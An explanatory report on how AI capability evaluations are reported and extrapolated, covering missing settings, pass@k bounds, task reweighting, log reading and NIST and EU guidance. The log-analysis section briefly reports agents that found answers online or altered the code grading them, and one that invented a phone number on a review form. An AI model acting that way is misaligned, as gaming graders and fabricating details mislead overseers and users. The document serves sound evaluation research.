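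*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results from 30 organisations. After duplicates were merged, the token limit was missing from 95.6% of the results and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent results recorded the limits on the run. In the 180 cases where the developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and the outside evaluators' contained 16.6% of them. These figures may somewhat overstate how much goes unreported, because the database draws on leaderboards and standard file formats and could miss a setting that a system card mentions only in its text.

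Some system cards do include such details. The blogger onyxdigital points out in *It was in the system card* that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reproduces UK AISI's findings in full, including the budget (100 million tokens per attempt) and the number of successes on one simulated network (8 of 10). But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers became less transparent in 2025 after improving the year before. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data.

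Papers that introduce benchmarks have similar gaps. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model about ten points apart and failing to determine, after an afternoon of reading, which one to cite. The scores came from different scaffolds, one of which had since changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 for disclosure, compared with 0.66 for four older benchmarks that don't involve agents. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring, so these averages are rough.

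### A score of 40% and no settings

Suppose a report says that a model solved 40% of 100 cybersecurity tasks but omits the settings. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking of any safety evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports.

If the successes are genuine, the report shows that the model can solve a fair share of these tasks in at least one setup. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 31% to 50%.

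We can put bounds on some other claims. The 40% might be the success rate for a single attempt, or it might be pass@10. Ten attempts can solve at most ten times as many tasks as one attempt does on average, so in general:

pass@k / k ≤ pass@1 ≤ pass@k

If the 40% is pass@10, the single-attempt rate is between 4% and 40%. If it is the single-attempt rate, pass@10 is between 40% and 99.4%, depending on how much the model's chances vary from task to task.

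| Claim | Does the report support it? |
|---|---|
| The model can solve a fair share of these tasks in some setup | Yes, if the successes are genuine |
| A single attempt succeeds at least 4% of the time | Yes, if the score counts at most ten attempts |
| The model would score at least 40% with more tokens | Only if the evaluator counts the best result in each run |
| The model can't solve the other 60 tasks | No |
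| The model is better than one that scored 35% in another report | No |
| The model is below a danger level of 50% | No |
| The model would solve 40% of a company's own tasks | No |

The 40% can't be compared with the other model's 35%, because the 40% might come from ten attempts and the 35% from one. Such differences between reports are common. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%.

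### Why borrowed corrections don't add up

It is difficult to fill the gaps with effect sizes from other studies, such as 10 points for a better scaffold and 20 for a larger budget. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this by starting from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applying nine downgrades, including less reasoning, a cheaper model, a weaker scaffold and fewer tools. They multiply the score by the fraction that remains after each downgrade, which leaves 12% of the original, or a score of about 10%.

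They warn that this is an illustration, not a measurement. Six of the nine fractions are estimates based on the nearest published comparisons. Several also mix a change of setting with a change of model. For example, the scaffold fraction, 0.53, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the drop probably comes from the older model. Small errors in the fractions also compound. Multiplied together, nine fractions of 0.95 leave 63% of the score, while nine of 0.90 leave 39%.

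Corrections can fail even when they come from the same model on the same test, because settings interact. In the ARC-AGI-3 results described earlier, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort in the standard scaffold. Maximum effort alone added about 45 points, and the adapted scaffold alone added about 80. Adding both gains to the starting score would give 143%, but the score with both changes was 98.6%.

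Adding the gains on the scale of log(p / (1 − p)) avoids impossible scores and predicts 99.7%. The real score was 98.6%, about five times as far from a perfect score. Predictions that use gains from other models and benchmarks will usually be less accurate.

### Naming what differs

In the 2010s, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a causal finding from one population holds in another, a problem they called transportability. Their method starts with a diagram of everything that affects the outcome, with a mark on each part that may differ between the two populations. The finding holds in the new population if researchers can calculate the effect there from the unmarked parts and whatever they can measure in that population. Someone who wants to extend a capability evaluation therefore has to name what differs between the test and the target conditions,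 measure those differences, and argue that everything else works the same way.

In the simplest case, only the mix of tasks differs. The evaluator can then reweight the results:

target score = Σ (share of each kind of task in the target) × (success rate on that kind in the test)

Suppose a test has 80 easy bugs and 20 hard ones, and a model fixes 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its score is 76%. If 70% of a company's bugs are hard, the model's estimated score there is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20%, or 41%. The standard error doubles from about 3 percentage points to about 6, because the new estimate relies mostly on the 20 hard bugs.

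The formula assumes that the model does as well on the company's hard bugs as on the test's hard bugs. If those hard bugs depend on facts that only the company's staff know, the success rate on them might be 5% instead of 20%, and the score would be about 31%. Reweighting cannot reveal this. Batalis gives an example from biology, where a model that can spot errors researchers planted in published lab protocols may still be unable to help someone work out why an experiment failed. Someone has to check whether success on one task predicts success on the other, even though the two sound alike.

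The evaluator also has to define the kinds of task before the run, so that they don't depend on what the model does. Zhang (2026) explains why in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and skills. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of the tasks where it chose to search the web and 60% of the tasks where it didn't. This doesn't show that searching hurts, since the model may search mainly when a task is hard. The evaluator also shouldn't use these two rates to predict performance in a scaffold where the model searches more often.

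Reweighting can't estimate performance on kinds of task that the test didn't include. Suppose the company's work is 30% easy bugs, 40% hard bugs and 30% tasks in a program that the model must operate by looking at the screen. The first two kinds contribute 27 and 8 points, and the third could contribute anything from 0 to 30, so the score could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Leaving out the third kind and rescaling the rest would give 50%, but this assumes that the model handles visual tasks as well as it handles an average bug. METR's much shorter time horizons for visual computer use suggest a score nearer the bottom of the range.

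If the scaffold or budget also changes, the success rate on every kind of task can change. The evaluator then has to run the model under the new conditions on at least some of the tasks.

### A procedure for extending a result

Few evaluators can afford to test every condition that might matter, but they can find out how far to trust an extrapolation. The steps below combine the methods discussed so far:

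1. The evaluator states the estimand. Zhang borrows a list from clinical trials, which have to specify the population, the treatment, the outcome, the handling of complications and the summary. For a software company, these might be the bugs reported next quarter, one version of a model in the company's scaffold with 5 million tokens, whether a reviewer accepts the fix, a rule that crashes count as failures, and the share accepted on the first attempt.
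2. The evaluator varies the settings that differ between the test and the target. Trying every combination of five settings with two values each takes 32 conditions, while changing one at a time takes six. The cheaper design misses interactions, so the evaluator should add the combination closest to the target.
3. The evaluator reads the logs to find out why attempts failed and whether the successes were genuine.
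4. The evaluator sets one condition aside, predicts its result in writing and only then runs it.
5. The evaluator scores the prediction and compares it with a simple guess, such as no change.
6. The evaluator reports a range for the target and the conditions under which it applies.
7. The evaluator tests again when any of those conditions change.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators report whether a test was designed to measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how several models compare under equal conditions.

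### Reading the logs

A log records everything the model received, did and submitted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which logs showed that a score was misleading. Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in blog posts or had changed the code that graded them. Other scores were too low. A scoring bug in METR's tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and on some benchmarks more than half of the failed tasks involved tool-use errors. In their own study of τ-bench's airline section, Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had caused the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how often agents succeed on all five attempts at a task.

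Logs help to show which failures a change of setting could remove. Suppose a model solved 40 of 100 tasks, ran out of tokens on 20, hit tool errors on 15 and reasoned badly on 25. A larger token budget can directly help only with the 20, so the score with that budget should be between 40% and 60%. Adding better tools would raise the upper limit to 75%. The true score will probably be below these upper limits, because a model that gets past one obstacle may run into another. If the model found the answers to five of the 40 solved tasks online, the lower limit for new tasks drops to 35%.

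The cause of a failure can differ from what a reader would infer from the score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that published an app in Apple's App Store. The agent asked for help signing in although it already had the credentials, then found the stored key itself and continued. It knew how to sign in but had lost track of what it had been given, which a scaffold with better memory might fix. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which was visible in the logs but would not show up in a pass-or-fail score.

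Logs can also show that the conditions weren't what the evaluator intended. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) tested agents inside a working scientific service and found that scaffold failures could be mistaken for model failures, and that agents could change the experiment's conditions when they had control over them.

How many logs to read depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed cases may be enough for a safety question, such as whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. Estimating the share of failures with a particular cause requires a random sample, and a sample of 50 logs is enough to estimate it to within about 14 percentage points. Readers have to use judgement and can miss things, but reading logs costs far less than running the evaluation again.

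### Predicting before running

A good test of an extrapolation method is to make it predict a result nobody has measured yet. The evaluator should hold out a whole condition, such as a scaffold or a budget, rather than a random set of tasks. For example, Ndzomga's score predictions were much worse for new scaffolds than for new systems in familiar scaffolds. The held-out condition should also differ from the tested conditions about as much as the target condition does.

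The company in the earlier example could set aside 60 of its own bugs, with the same 30/70 mix of easy and hard. Reweighting predicts that the model will fix 41% of them. The 95% range is about 23% to 59%, allowing for chance in both the original test and the 60 new bugs. If the model fixes 20 bugs (33%), the result is consistent with the prediction and much closer to it than to the original 76%. If it fixes seven (12%), the company's bugs are probably harder than test bugs of the same kind, and reweighting shouldn't be used for its other bugs.

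Statisticians have a standard score for such ranges, in which lower is better. For a 95% range, measured in percentage points:

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the result fell outside it

If the result is 33%, a range of 23% to 59% scores 36, its width in percentage points. A range of 36% to 46% looks more impressive but scores 10 + 40 × 3, or 130, because it misses the result by 3 points. The rule penalises both overconfident forecasters and those who give very wide ranges to be safe.

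One correct prediction is weak evidence, especially with a range this wide. After 20 predictions, about 19 results should have fallen inside their 95% ranges, and a much lower number would show that the ranges are too narrow. Once the company has tested the model on 60 of its own bugs, it has a direct estimate for similar bugs and may not need to extrapolate to them. The record of predictions is more useful for the next case, such as another team's bugs or a new model.

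### Stating the range and testing again

A careful claim states the conditions it covers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) states that its agents had 20 to 40 model calls per task at temperature 0, and that its scores reflect what minimal scaffolds achieve rather than what is achievable in general. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, doesn't rank its top models because the best wasn't significantly better than the next five. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research, finds that the leading agent changes with the spending limit per run, so naming the best agent on that test means little unless the limit is also given.

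Claims can also become outdated when the tested system changes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) observes that providers update deployed systems between announced versions without telling anyone, and limits its findings to the period of data collection. Moghadasi and Ghaderi add that a provider can start using the same name for a different model without saying so, so they ask papers to give the date of each run.

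The evaluator can catch such changes by rerunning a small fixed set of tasks every week. If reruns vary as much as they did on the hard coding tasks, two runs of 50 tasks will typically differ by about 5 points by chance, so a change of more than 10 points would be a good reason to repeat the full evaluation. The evaluator should also test again after any known change to the scaffold, tools, budget or mix of tasks. When the claim is that a model *can't* do something, a better elicitation method is another reason to retest, even if the model hasn't changed.

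### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers reporting better than extrapolation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute, drafted AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes.

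A second NIST report, AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), covers extrapolation from a benchmark's own questions to similar questions in general. It recommends fitting an explicit statistical model to the results, which can estimate how hard each question is and split the variation in scores by source. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report says evaluators often confuse an AI model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions with its accuracy on similar questions. Accuracy on similar questions is more uncertain, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder.

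Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes the same point with an example. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. But the interval covers only new questions of the same kind under the same settings, and the score could easily fall outside it with another scaffold. Under the guidance, evaluators should also state the purpose of the test, the intended context of use, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. These details would supply most of what is missing from the 40% report.

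The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to the procedure above. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks developers to evaluate models with elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could manage, and with the scaffolds and tools expected in ordinary use. Safety margins should account for weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Developers can know that accuracy only if they have kept a record of predictions and results, but the code doesn't require them to predict the result for a held-out condition and score the prediction. Signatories also have to update their reports when new tools or more computing power during use materially change what a model can do. The full reports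 go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

Some details should stay private. The Canadian guidance advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions, working jailbreaks and enough of the test set to keep it out of training data. Token budgets, scaffold versions and numbers of attempts rarely fall into these categories. When details must be withheld, an independent reviewer could check them and confirm the result, which earns credit under the STREAM standard. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that almost no company gets genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

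### What it costs

Reporting the settings takes almost no extra work, since the evaluator had to choose them to run the test. Varying them is more expensive. A full *BABA-Bench* evaluation, with three runs of every task, costs about $28 to $770 per model. Six conditions would cost roughly $170 to $4,600 per model, and all 32 combinations of five two-option settings would cost roughly $900 to $25,000. A frontier developer can easily afford this, but a university group that wants to compare 14 models may not be able to.

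An evaluator with little money should probably start with the logs, because they show which settings are worth varying. If no attempt ran out of tokens, for instance, testing a larger token budget is unlikely to be the best use of the next $1,000. The evaluator should then test a small sample from the target itself. Fifty of a company's own tasks, run once each in its own scaffold, give a success rate with a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, but it reflects the combined effect of every difference between the original test and the target, including any that nobody had identified.

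A regulator can't sample real attacks in this way, so it has to rely more on varied settings and strong red teams. Their cost should be weighed against the importance of the decision they inform. Spending $25,000 to choose between two similar coding assistants would be wasteful for a small company, but trivial for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release to millions of people.
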